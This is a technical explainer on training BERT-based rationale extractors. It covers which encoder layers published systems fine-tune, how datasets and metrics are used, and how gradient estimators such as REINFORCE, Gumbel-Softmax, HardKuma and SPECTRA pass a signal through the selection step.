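# Fine-tuning pre-trained Transformers for rationale extraction: the whole model or only the top layers

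## How a rationale extractor works and which of its parts can be trained

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, for example "positive" to a review. A rationale extractor also marks the words that support the label, called the rationale, so that a reader can check the decision against those words instead of the whole text. Most extractors consist of two neural networks. A selector picks the words, and a predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design with small recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. Many later systems use a pre-trained Transformer such as BERT instead. Its weights have already been trained on a huge body of text, and whoever builds the extractor has to decide which of them to train further.

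### One review, from text to label

Lei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a review from the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate. The reviewer gave the beer five stars for its look. Twelve tokens (words or punctuation marks) from the middle of the review are enough to follow the process:

| Text | i | thought | it | was | delicious | . | a | very | pleasant | ruby | red-amber | color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
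| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The selector computes the probability that each token belongs to the rationale. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) implements this with a recurrent network that runs over the text in both directions and a linear layer that turns the network's state at each position into that probability. The system then draws a one or a zero for each token, and these draws form the mask. Multiplying each token's vector by its mask value sets the unselected tokens' vectors to zero, so only the phrase about the color reaches the predictor. The predictor should then output a value close to 1.0, since Lei and colleagues rescale the five stars to the interval from 0 to 1.

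"Delicious" gets a zero here because it praises the beer rather than its appearance, even though it is the most positive word in the passage. The training data don't show which words to select, since they consist of reviews and ratings with no words marked.

The word "encoder" causes some confusion in this literature. Lei and colleagues call the predictor the encoder and the selector the generator. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationale extraction, calls the selector the encoder and the predictor the decoder. In work on BERT, an encoder is a network that turns tokens into vectors, so the selector and predictor each contain one or share one.

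### The training objective

Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimize a single cost. Write x for the text, y for the true rating, z for the mask, and θ_s and θ_p for the weights of selector and predictor. The objective of Lei and colleagues is then:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_p}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{sel}(x)}\Big[\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|\Big]$$

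The squared difference is the task loss, which measures how far the predictor's output, computed from the selected words alone, is from the true rating. For labels instead of ratings, cross-entropy replaces it. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected token, which keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between zero and one in the mask, which favors phrases over scattered words.

In the example, the six-word phrase incurs a penalty of 6λ₁ for its length and 1λ₂ for its single switch. Selecting "delicious", "pleasant" and "color" halves the length but takes five switches, for a penalty of 3λ₁ + 5λ₂. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their beer experiments, which gives the phrase the lower penalty, 8λ₁ against 13λ₁. But "delicious" alone would incur only 5λ₁. Only the task loss discourages that selection, and it may be low as well if people who find a beer delicious also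 tend to like its look. This is one way degeneration can occur, in which training settles on a poor rationale from which the predictor still gets the label right.

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over all the masks the selector might draw, weighted by their probabilities. There are too many masks to compute this average exactly. Twelve tokens already allow 4,096, and a review of average length, about 145 words, allows more than 10⁴³. Training therefore uses sampled masks and needs an estimator to carry the error signal back through the sampling.

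Many later systems replace the plain count of selected tokens by the distance from a target. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, for instance, use

$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{l}-s\right|$$

where l is the length of the text and s the desired sparsity, the share of the text to select. With s = 0.1 the penalty vanishes when the selector keeps exactly a tenth of the tokens. Experimenters can then compare systems at equal sparsity, commonly 10%, 20% or 30%. Under the original penalty they have to find the right λ₁ by trial.

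### The parts of a BERT encoder

Lei and colleagues' selector has between 323,000 and 358,000 parameters. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses BERT-base for its main experiments, which has 110 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

At the bottom, an embedding table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a vector for its position in the text. (BERT splits rare words into pieces, so one word may occupy several tokens.) The 12 layers follow. In every layer each attention head computes three transformed versions of its input vectors, the queries Q, keys K and values V, and combines them:

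$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad H=AV$$

d_k is the dimension of a key vector. Row i of A contains token i's attention weights over every token in the text, including itself, and H contains the resulting weighted sums. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and its output goes to the next layer.

So after one layer, the vector for "pleasant" also contains information about "color" and "delicious". *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) stresses that such a contextual vector may encode information from any token in the text. This helps the selector distinguish a pleasant color from a pleasant smell. But if the predictor reused the selector's contextual vectors for the six chosen words, it would also receive information about the other words. To prevent this, the predictor has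 to start again from the selected words alone.

An output head, usually a single linear layer, sits on top of the encoder. The selector's head converts each token's final vector into a probability. The predictor's head needs one vector for the whole input, which is either pooled from the token vectors or taken from a marker that BERT places at the start. Both heads begin with random weights, so they have to be trained in any case.

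In BERT-base, the embeddings hold about 24 million weights and each layer about 7 million, while the simplest selector head has 769. An extractor with two separate encoders has twice as many embedding and layer weights. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), a framework for training extractors, compares this design with one in which both heads sit on a shared encoder. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also shares the encoder but runs it twice, on the full text to select words and on the selected words to predict. When the encoder is shared, every update made to improve prediction also changes the selection.

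### Freezing, fine-tuning and the two senses of "end to end"

Freezing a layer means leaving its pre-trained weights unchanged during training. Freezing the whole encoder leaves only the heads and any other new layers on top to train. Partial fine-tuning also updates the encoder's top layers and freezes the rest. Updating the top two layers of BERT-base, for example, changes about 14 million of its 110 million weights. Full fine-tuning updates every layer. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight should change, can still carry the error signal through a frozen layer to something below it, including a mask at the predictor's input.

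The phrase "end to end" can mean two things. It can mean that the predictor's error reaches the selector through the selection step, which is how Lei and colleagues use it when they describe training their two networks jointly. It can also mean that training changes all the weights. Jain and colleagues apply the term to their BERT version of Lei and colleagues' model, which is correct only in the first sense because they fine-tune just the top two layers of each encoder.

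All four combinations exist, or very nearly:

| | Only the top two layers tuned | All Transformer layers tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Signal passes through the selection | Joint BERT model of DeYoung and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
| Selector and predictor trained separately | Jain and colleagues | BERT-to-BERT pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues |

FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores each word's importance to it. The highest-scoring words become the rationale, and a new classifier is trained on these alone. The new classifier's errors are not used to train the selector. The pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues trains a selector on human-marked rationales and then trains a predictor independently. Its place in the table is inferred from the description, which gives BERT's standard training settings and mentions no frozen layers,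 but names the top two layers for the joint model. Yuan and colleagues divide a single BERT between the two tasks, with the lower layers selecting and the upper ones predicting, and train the Transformer layers together with the selection.

Only systems in the upper right cell are fully end to end. When a paper reports that end-to-end training failed or succeeded, it is worth checking which cell its system belongs in.

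### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from beer reviews. BeerAdvocate supplies about 1.5 million of them, with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste, and an overall score. The test set is 994 reviews in which people marked which sentences concern which aspect. The ratings are strongly correlated. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% and a maximum of 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. A selector trained for appearance can therefore pick words about taste and still allow the appearance rating to be predicted quite well.

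To reduce the problem, Lei and colleagues built a decorrelated subset for each aspect. They used linear regression to predict each rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, leaving 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They dropped taste as a target because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%. Liu and colleagues (2022) use these subsets. Yuan and colleagues deliberately use the original, correlated dataset as the harder test. For their comparison with other BERT-based methods, they remove all texts over a length of 120, following earlier work.

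These choices matter a good deal when interpreting results. At about 10% sparsity, the method of Yuan and colleagues scores a rationale F1 of 56.8 for appearance on the short texts and 70.0 in the comparison without the length filter. This 13-point gap is as large as many of the differences that papers report between methods.

HotelReview works the same way, with star ratings for location, service and cleanliness. Current practice on both datasets is to convert the ratings into two classes. Yuan and colleagues count a rescaled rating of at least 0.6 as positive and one of at most 0.4 as negative.

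ERASER, the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, brings together seven tasks with human-marked rationales:

| Task | What the label states | Training examples | Mean length in tokens | Share marked in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 7,958 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 6,363 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
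| Movies | Positive or negative review | 1,600 | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Claim supported or refuted | 97,957 | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Proposed answer true or false | 24,029 | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Correct choice among five answers | 8,733 | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 549,309 | 16 | 27.3% |

Movies and MultiRC are the most common datasets in work on BERT-based extractors. A movie review usually contains many phrases that reveal the verdict, so several different rationales would be adequate. In MultiRC, the evidence for an answer is spread over several sentences, and a selector that misses one may not provide enough to answer the question. Movie reviews also exceed BERT's 512-token limit, and their training annotations are incomplete. Annotators marked 9% of the text in the training set, but about 31% in the test set, where DeYoung and colleagues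 asked for all the evidence.

### Measuring a rationale

Task accuracy, the share of labels that the predictor gets right, is a poor guide to how well the extractor selects rationales. On the service aspect of HotelReview, Liu and colleagues (2022) report that the basic framework has higher accuracy than their own method (97.5% against 94.5%), but its rationales agree less well with the human ones (an F1 of 33.5 against 44.8).

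Rationale F1 measures that agreement. Precision is the share of selected tokens that people also marked, recall is the share of human-marked tokens that the selector found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The score can look harsh for the six-word phrase that Lei and colleagues present as a model rationale, because the beer annotations cover whole sentences. The sentence about the ruby red-amber color is 22 words long. If an annotator marks all of it, the phrase has perfect precision but a recall of only 27%, which gives an F1 of 43.

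Sparsity, the share of the text selected, also limits the F1 a selector can reach, so an F1 score means very little unless the sparsity is also reported. Yuan and colleagues report an F1 of 70.0 for appearance at 10.4% sparsity, with a precision of 96.5 and a recall of 54.9. These figures imply that the annotators marked about 18% of the text, so even a perfect selector limited to 10.4% could reach an F1 of only about 72.5. At 19.5% sparsity, the same method scores 89.0.

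A rationale should be faithful as well as plausible. A plausible rationale is one that people find convincing, while a faithful one reflects the information that the model actually used, even if it doesn't look sensible. Liu and colleagues (2022) show a negative beer review from which the basic framework selected a single dash, and the predictor still output the right label. The dash is faithful because the predictor received no other text.

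Extractors of this type are faithful by design, provided that no information about unselected words leaks to the predictor. Jain and colleagues concede that this faithfulness does not explain why the selector chose those words or how the predictor uses them. Liu and colleagues (2025) add that a rationale can be faithful to the predictor and still misrepresent the data, if the link between the selected words and the label comes only from how the selector chooses words.

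For classifiers that do read the full text, faithfulness needs measuring. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, and r the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

Sufficiency measures how much the model's prediction changes when it sees only the rationale instead of the full text, and should be low. Comprehensiveness measures the change when the rationale is removed from the text, and should be high. In the beer review, a rationale about color might well be sufficient but not comprehensive, since the remaining text still includes "relatively brilliant finish", which is also evidence about the beer's look.

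In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) give an example of negative sufficiency. A model assigns a sentence about a family film a 0.6 probability of being positive, but assigns the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" alone 0.8. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.2, because the surrounding words lowered the probability of the label. After testing four models on six datasets, they conclude that sufficiency mainly captures this influence of the context. The score also depends on the model. With the same human rationales, it was positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer encoder. One problem is that a rationale on its own is often an ungrammatical fragment, unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

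Asking people to label an example from its rationale tests plausibility more directly than F1 does. Jain and colleagues did this with 100 test examples per task. People labeled 92% of movie reviews correctly from FRESH's contiguous rationales, 88% from the joint model's rationales, and 84% from random stretches of the same length. On MultiRC, they labeled 69% correctly from FRESH's rationales but did worse with the joint model's rationales (57%) than with random text (65%). With rationales marked by people, they labeled 87% correctly.

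## Which layers published systems train, and the reasons they give

Many of the best-known rationale extractors did not use a pre-trained Transformer. They ran recurrent networks, often GRUs (gated recurrent units), over GloVe vectors, which give each word one pre-trained vector regardless of its context. The common claim that most extractors freeze their pre-trained encoder or tune only part of it therefore describes several influential experiments with BERT, but not the field as a whole.

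*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents RTP, a single BERT that both classifies a text and scores its words, and compares it with five earlier extractors. Four of the five originally had no Transformer: the selector and predictor of Lei and colleagues; the three-player game (Yu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a second predictor that reads only the unselected words; CAR (Chang and colleagues, 2019), which selects a separate rationale for each class; and A2R (2021), which adds a predictor that reads a soft weighting of the words instead of a strict selection. Brinner and Zarrieß wrote their own BERT versions of the first three. For A2R they used a BERT version by Storek and colleagues, whose own 2023 method was the fifth extractor.

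FR also used GRUs in its main experiments and BERT only in a side test. Jain and colleagues added BERT to Lei and colleagues' method and to a 2019 method by Bastings, Aziz and Titov so that the comparison with FRESH would be fair. VIB, a 2020 extractor that limits how much information the mask can carry, is an early exception because it used BERT-base from the start.

Lei and colleagues' method now has at least four BERT versions, all made by other researchers. DeYoung and colleagues and Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers in theirs. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*. Brinner and Zarrieß mention no frozen layers. Readers who find "Lei et al." with BERT in a results table therefore need to check whose version it is and which layers it trains.

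The newest system in the table below is REKD (Dai and Goebel, 2026, *Learn from A Rationalist*), which trains a small extractor to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one. In the table, "probably" marks settings inferred from an incomplete description, and a dash marks systems with no Transformer layers to train.

| System | Year | Encoder | Transformer layers trained | Reason given |
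|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 2016 | Recurrent network | – | – |
| Three-player game, CAR, Bastings and colleagues | 2019 | Not a Transformer | – | – |
| A2R | 2021 | GRU | – | – |
| FR | 2022 | GRU in the main experiments | – | – |
| Joint model of DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | BERT-base with an LSTM on top | Top two | None |
| BERT-LSTM classifier of DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | BERT-base with an LSTM on top | Probably the top two | None |
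| FRESH, by Jain and colleagues | 2020 | BERT-base, RoBERTa-base or SciBERT | Top two | Resource constraints |
| Five methods retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | BERT | Top two | None |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues | 2019 | BERT-base or SciBERT | Probably all | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2025 | BERT-base | All | The method is meant to make this work |
| RTP, by Brinner and Zarrieß | 2025 | BERT-base or PubMedBERT | Probably all | None |
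| REKD, by Dai and Goebel | 2026 | BERT-base, BERT-small and BERT-mini | Probably all | None |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a different pre-training recipe. SciBERT and PubMedBERT learned from scientific and biomedical texts.

### Systems that tune the top two layers

None of these systems freezes a whole Transformer and trains only a network on top of it. The BERT-plus-LSTM models in ERASER pass BERT's output through an LSTM (a recurrent network) before selecting or classifying anything. DeYoung and colleagues added the LSTM to their classifier to handle texts over BERT's 512-token limit, not as a substitute for tuning BERT. BERT processes these texts in pieces, and the LSTM then runs over the joined output. The classifier uses the same hyperparameters as their joint model, so it presumably tunes the same two layers.

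Jain and colleagues used this setting for every part of FRESH and for their BERT versions of the two joint methods, so they didn't compare a fully tuned model with a partly tuned one.

The shared setting, in which the lower layers stay frozen, may still favor FRESH and could explain some of its lead over the method of Bastings and colleagues. Jain and colleagues warn that methods like that one tend to zero the vectors of unselected words, which may harm the training of a Transformer, especially when its lower layers are frozen. A plausible explanation is that the lower layers never received such vectors in pre-training and cannot adapt to them while frozen. FRESH avoids the problem because its final classifier receives an ordinary, shorter text.

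Zhang and colleagues froze BERT's embeddings and first ten layers, again leaving two to train, in five methods: RNP (Lei and colleagues' original), VIB, FR, SPECTRA and DR. SPECTRA computes its mask by solving a constrained optimization problem, and DR gives the selector and the predictor different learning rates. The study tested whether an attacker could change the rationale but not the predicted label by inserting a few meaningless words into the text. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT encoders make rationales easier to disturb. Since every BERT in the study had ten frozen layers, this may not hold for fully tuned ones.

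The three publications with the same setting did not choose it independently, so their agreement is limited evidence of an established best practice. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace coauthored both ERASER and FRESH, and the joint models in the two papers share a software library, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a limit of 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The second project most likely inherited its settings from the first. None of the three teams explains why it chose two layers rather than one or four.

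### Systems that appear to tune every layer

Full fine-tuning is harder to confirm, because researchers who do it often don't mention it. Dai and Goebel write that all their BERT models start from pre-trained weights, and they give a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical value for tuning a whole BERT. Brinner and Zarrieß train the classifying part of RTP like any standard classifier. Neither pair mentions freezing any layers. In PyTorch, the most common library for such work, a pre-trained model normally loads with all its layers trainable, and freezing them takes an extra step, so the lack of any mention of freezing suggests full fine-tuning.

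It isn't proof, though, because the BERT-LSTM classifier in ERASER would also look fully tuned to someone who read only its own short description and not the settings it inherits from the joint model. The code for both RTP and REKD is public. Readers can settle the question by checking whether the code sets `requires_grad` to `False` for any weights and which weights it passes to the optimizer, since any weights left out stay unchanged.

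A list of frozen layers can also miss weights that are treated as fixed in only one pass through the network. RTP runs each training text through the network a second time, with the words outside the rationale faded out, to check whether the rationale supports the label. Brinner and Zarrieß let the result change how the model scores words but not how it classifies the altered text. The second pass therefore treats the weights as fixed, although no layer is frozen for the whole of training.

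### Why many researchers stayed with GRUs

BERT appeared in 2018, so Lei and colleagues could not have used it. Researchers who kept GRUs in later years give two main reasons.

One reason for choosing an encoder is to keep results comparable with earlier work. A standard setup is a 200-dimensional GRU over 100-dimensional GloVe vectors. If a new method also switched to BERT, readers could not tell whether the method or the encoder had produced the gain. This is a good reason when comparing methods, but it has no bearing on whether BERT can be tuned inside an extractor. It also favors BERT when earlier work used BERT. Brinner and Zarrieß chose BERT-base for movie reviews partly to stay consistent with earlier work and partly to reuse existing code.

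The other reason is that in experiments from 2022, BERT versions of several extractors produced much worse rationales than GRU versions on beer and hotel reviews. Later researchers cite these results to explain why their main experiments use GRUs. They suggest that a larger model may overfit more easily to spurious correlations, or that a stronger encoder may detect and exploit tiny irregularities in the selected text. These explanations are conjectures, not findings from experiments that isolated the cause.

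There is also evidence on the other side. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, Storek and colleagues found that their BERT version of A2R outperformed the GRU original. Dai and Goebel jointly trained a BERT-base selector and a BERT-base predictor on IMDB movie reviews. With 9.7% of the tokens selected, the system labeled 91.2% of the reviews correctly, compared with 91.4% for a BERT-base that read the full reviews. These are averages over ten runs, and accuracy varied little between runs.

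So joint training with BERT can produce an accurate predictor, but this doesn't answer the complaint about bad rationales. Dai and Goebel did not measure agreement with human rationales, which they reject as an objective standard. They give the example of a model that bases a cancer diagnosis on the name of the hospital. A person would prefer a rationale about symptoms, but the model learned to use the hospital's name from biased data, and showing it warns the user not to trust the prediction. This is a fair argument for faithful rationales, but it doesn't show whether their extractor selects sensible words or uses the kind of shortcut that the GRU users worry about. They acknowledge that extractors of this type remain vulnerable to such shortcuts.

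### Memory, computing time and hyperparameter search

Jain and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who give a reason for freezing layers. They mention "resource constraints" in passing but don't say whether they lacked memory or computing time.

Memory was clearly a problem for long texts, because the memory that attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Jain and colleagues cite this when describing how they encoded movie reviews, in pieces of 512 tokens with an LSTM on top. DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT at all on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, which have by far the longest texts in ERASER, so they used GloVe vectors there and had no BERT layers to choose between. Their joint model also used GloVe for FEVER, although FEVER's texts are much shorter.

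Zhang and colleagues' reason for training fewer layers has to be inferred. It may have been limited memory. They worked on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and trained their BERT models in batches of 8 to 32 texts, compared with 128 to 512 for their GRU models. They also added up the BERT gradients from four batches before each update, a standard remedy when larger batches don't fit in memory. Another possible reason is the size of the study. Five methods on five datasets, each trained with and without human rationales, make 50 BERT configurations, and training fewer layers reduces the compute each one needs.

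Better hardware has weakened the memory argument, at least for short texts. Dai and Goebel report that a single 48 GB graphics card was enough for each of their experiments, including those with two BERT-base encoders. They cut the IMDB reviews to 256 tokens and used batches of 32.

Jain and colleagues object to the time and energy that hyperparameter search takes in the joint training method of Lei and colleagues. This objection applies whichever layers are trained, so it is not a reason to freeze any. A poor choice of the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ can make the selector keep the whole text or nothing. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations in each search and had to search again whenever they changed the target length of the rationale. If each of their five datasets had its own search at both of the lengths they tested, that makes 200 training runs. FRESH has no such weights to tune, and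 the method of Bastings and colleagues adjusts its penalty weights during training.

Newer systems still need such searches. Dai and Goebel set the weight of the length penalty on IMDB by trying six values for each of three sizes of BERT. They planned ten runs for each combination, or about 180 in total. Across all their tasks, they used up to 120 graphics cards at once. Freezing layers would reduce the computation in each run but not the number of runs.

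## Passing a learning signal through the selection step

In joint training, the selector learns from the predictor's error, which has to pass back through the mask. Backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Suppose the selector gives "pleasant" in the beer review a probability of 0.7, and the system keeps every token above 0.5. The mask value is 1 and would still be 1 at a probability of 0.71, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps, and the gradient there is undefined. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes the same problem for any layer that picks the highest-scoring option. Drawing the mask at random doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each drawn value is also either 0 or 1.

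### REINFORCE

Lei and colleagues use REINFORCE, which needs no gradient through the mask. In the expected cost that training minimizes, only the probability p(z|x) of each mask z depends directly on the selector's weights θ_s, so the gradient is a sum of costs times ∂p/∂θ_s. Because ∂p equals p times ∂log p, this sum is itself an average over masks:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{cost}(z)]}{\partial\theta_s}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial\log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta_s}\right]$$

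The system can therefore sample a few masks, run the predictor on each, and multiply each loss by the gradient of that mask's log-probability. The predictor's weights are trained with the ordinary gradient, averaged over the same masks.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Let s be the selector's score for one token and p = σ(s) the probability of selecting it, where σ is the sigmoid function. The log-probability term is then z − p. Suppose "pleasant" has p = 0.7, and the cost is 0.5 with the word in the rationale and 0.6 without it. The true gradient is −0.021, so training should raise the score a little. But a single draw gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if the word is selected and 0.6 × (−0.7) = −0.42 if it isn't, so on average seven draws in ten push the score the wrong way. In a real review, the cost also depends on which other tokens are in the mask, which adds more noise.

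A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the recent average cost, from the cost. With a baseline of 0.53, the two estimates in the example become −0.009 and −0.049. The average is still −0.021, and both estimates now have the right sign.

### Gumbel-Softmax and the straight-through estimator

Gumbel-Softmax lets the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training. It separates the random part of the draw from the part that depends on the selector, so that the gradient can pass through the second part. For each token the system draws two noise values, g₁ for selecting it and g₀ for leaving it out, each computed as −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. The mask value is

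$$m=\sigma\left(\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}+g_1-g_0}{\tau}\right)$$

where the temperature τ controls how close m comes to 0 or 1. For "pleasant" with p = 0.7, the log-odds term is 0.85. Two possible draws give:

| | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers u₁ and u₀ | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Noise g₁ and g₀ | 0.67 and 0.37 | 0.09 and 1.50 |
| Log-odds plus g₁ − g₀ | 1.15 | −0.57 |
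| Mask value at τ = 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Mask value at τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient of m with respect to s at τ = 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gradient of m with respect to s at τ = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

In the first draw at τ = 0.7, the predictor receives the vector for "pleasant" multiplied by 0.84. Suppose backpropagation through the predictor gives a gradient of −0.5 for this mask value, so that increasing it would lower the loss. The gradient for the score is then −0.5 × 0.19, or about −0.10, and training raises the score. The mask value exceeds 0.5 with a probability of exactly 70%, so the noise preserves the selector's probability. At τ = 0.1 the mask is almost binary, but hardly any gradient reaches the score in these two draws.

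*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced VIB, fixes τ at 0.7 throughout. Its printed formula has only one noise value and uses log p in place of the log-odds. Taken literally, that formula would give a token with probability 1 a mask value above 0.5 only 63% of the time, so the version with two draws is the better one to reimplement.

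With a soft mask, the predictor's input during training differs from its input at test time. In the second draw above, 31% of "pleasant" still reaches the predictor even though the draw did not select the word. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues switch to a hard selection of the highest-scoring part of the text, and the predictor was not trained on input in quite that form.

The straight-through estimator removes this mismatch. It uses a mask of strictly 0s and 1s in the forward pass, but computes the gradient in the backward pass as if the mask had been soft. The simplest version copies the gradient of the mask value directly to the score. Another version uses the Gumbel-Softmax gradient, so in the first draw the predictor would receive the whole of "pleasant" while the score still received −0.5 × 0.19. In PyTorch this can be written as `hard + soft - soft.detach()`. The gradient is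 biased because it is computed from a different function than the one that produced the loss. Wu reports that the estimator still works well in practice and that researchers are trying to explain why.

A more recent alternative keeps the hard selection of the top k% of tokens and estimates the gradient by comparing two selections. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, use this approach, which makes one selection from the noisy scores and another after shifting the scores in the direction that should lower the loss:

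$$\nabla_s L\approx r(s+\epsilon)-r(s-\lambda\nabla_r L+\epsilon)$$

Here r is the top-k% selection, ε the noise and λ the size of the shift, which their method sets automatically. A token that enters the rationale only after the shift gets a gradient of −1, which raises its score. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would move the scores the wrong way.)

### The HardKuma distribution

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted masks with exact zeros and ones that still allow a gradient. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the open interval from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs both for every token. The system then draws a uniform random number u and computes

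$$k=\left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a},\qquad t=l+(r-l)k,\qquad h=\min(1,\max(0,t))$$

The second step stretches the interval to run from l to r, for example from −0.1 to 1.1. The third sets every value below 0 to exactly 0 and every value above 1 to exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5 and these limits, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between. Applying the same procedure to a two-class Gumbel-Softmax gives the Hard Concrete distribution, which *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes.

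A draw that lands outside the interval passes no gradient from the predictor. The length penalty still provides a gradient, because the probability of an exact zero has a closed formula. This makes the expected number of selected tokens a smooth function of a and b. Bastings and colleagues use this to set a target for the share of text selected, with a multiplier on the penalty that rises when the system selects more than the target and falls when it selects less. On beer reviews, with recurrent networks and 7% of the text selected, 89.8% of the words their system chose for palate were in the human-marked sentences. Their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' method reached 80.5%.

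### SPECTRA's constrained selection

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, do without random draws. They treat the mask as the solution of an optimization problem:

$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^L}\;\sum_i s_i z_i+\sum_i r_{i,i+1}\,z_i z_{i+1}-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i z_i\le B$$

The first sum rewards tokens with high scores, the second rewards neighbors that are both in the rationale, and B is the budget, the largest number of tokens allowed. Without the squared term, the solution would jump from one set of tokens to another as the scores changed, and the gradient would again be zero almost everywhere. The squared term makes it move smoothly. (The formula is a simplified way of writing the problem. A solver called LP-SparseMAP handles the products of neighboring mask values.)

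In an example with no reward for neighbors, four tokens have scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and the budget is 2. The solution subtracts 0.05 from every score and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, which gives a mask of 1, 0.85, 0.15 and 0. If the second score rises slightly, the second mask value rises by half as much and the third falls by the same amount. The gradient therefore reaches only the second and third tokens, which share the unit of budget left over after the first token. The first and fourth tokens receive no gradient until the scores change enough to move their mask values away from 1 and 0.

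The method guarantees the length of the rationale and always gives the same mask for the same scores, but it is slower. An epoch on IMDB took 600 seconds, compared with 120 each for REINFORCE and HardKuma. On beer reviews the difference was smaller, with an epoch taking 85 seconds, compared with 75 for HardKuma.

### A comparison over five random seeds

Guerreiro and Martins also compared the estimators, using the same networks and five random seeds for each. The table gives means, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. For REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax, the rationale is the highest-scoring stretch of a fixed length.

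| Estimator | Hotel reviews, task F1 | Hotel reviews, rationale F1 | Beer reviews, rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) | 0.15 (0.14–0.15) | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
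| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

HardKuma has the best single run on beer reviews but also the worst, because with some seeds it selected nothing. Readers can't see this variation in an average over seeds, or in a paper that reports only its best run. The baseline that looks useful in the arithmetic above made no consistent difference here.

These models used frozen GloVe vectors and a recurrent network with 1.8 million trainable weights, so the ranking may not carry over to BERT. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt both VIB and SPECTRA with two BERT-base encoders each, to test whether extractors can ignore misleading sentences that an attacker adds to a text. On beer reviews, VIB was as accurate as a BERT that read the full text (93.8%), so Gumbel-Softmax can at least train an accurate BERT predictor. When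 the added sentence described an ugly or beautiful carpet, VIB's accuracy dropped to 83.1% and the full-text model's to 61.6%.

### Where to apply the mask

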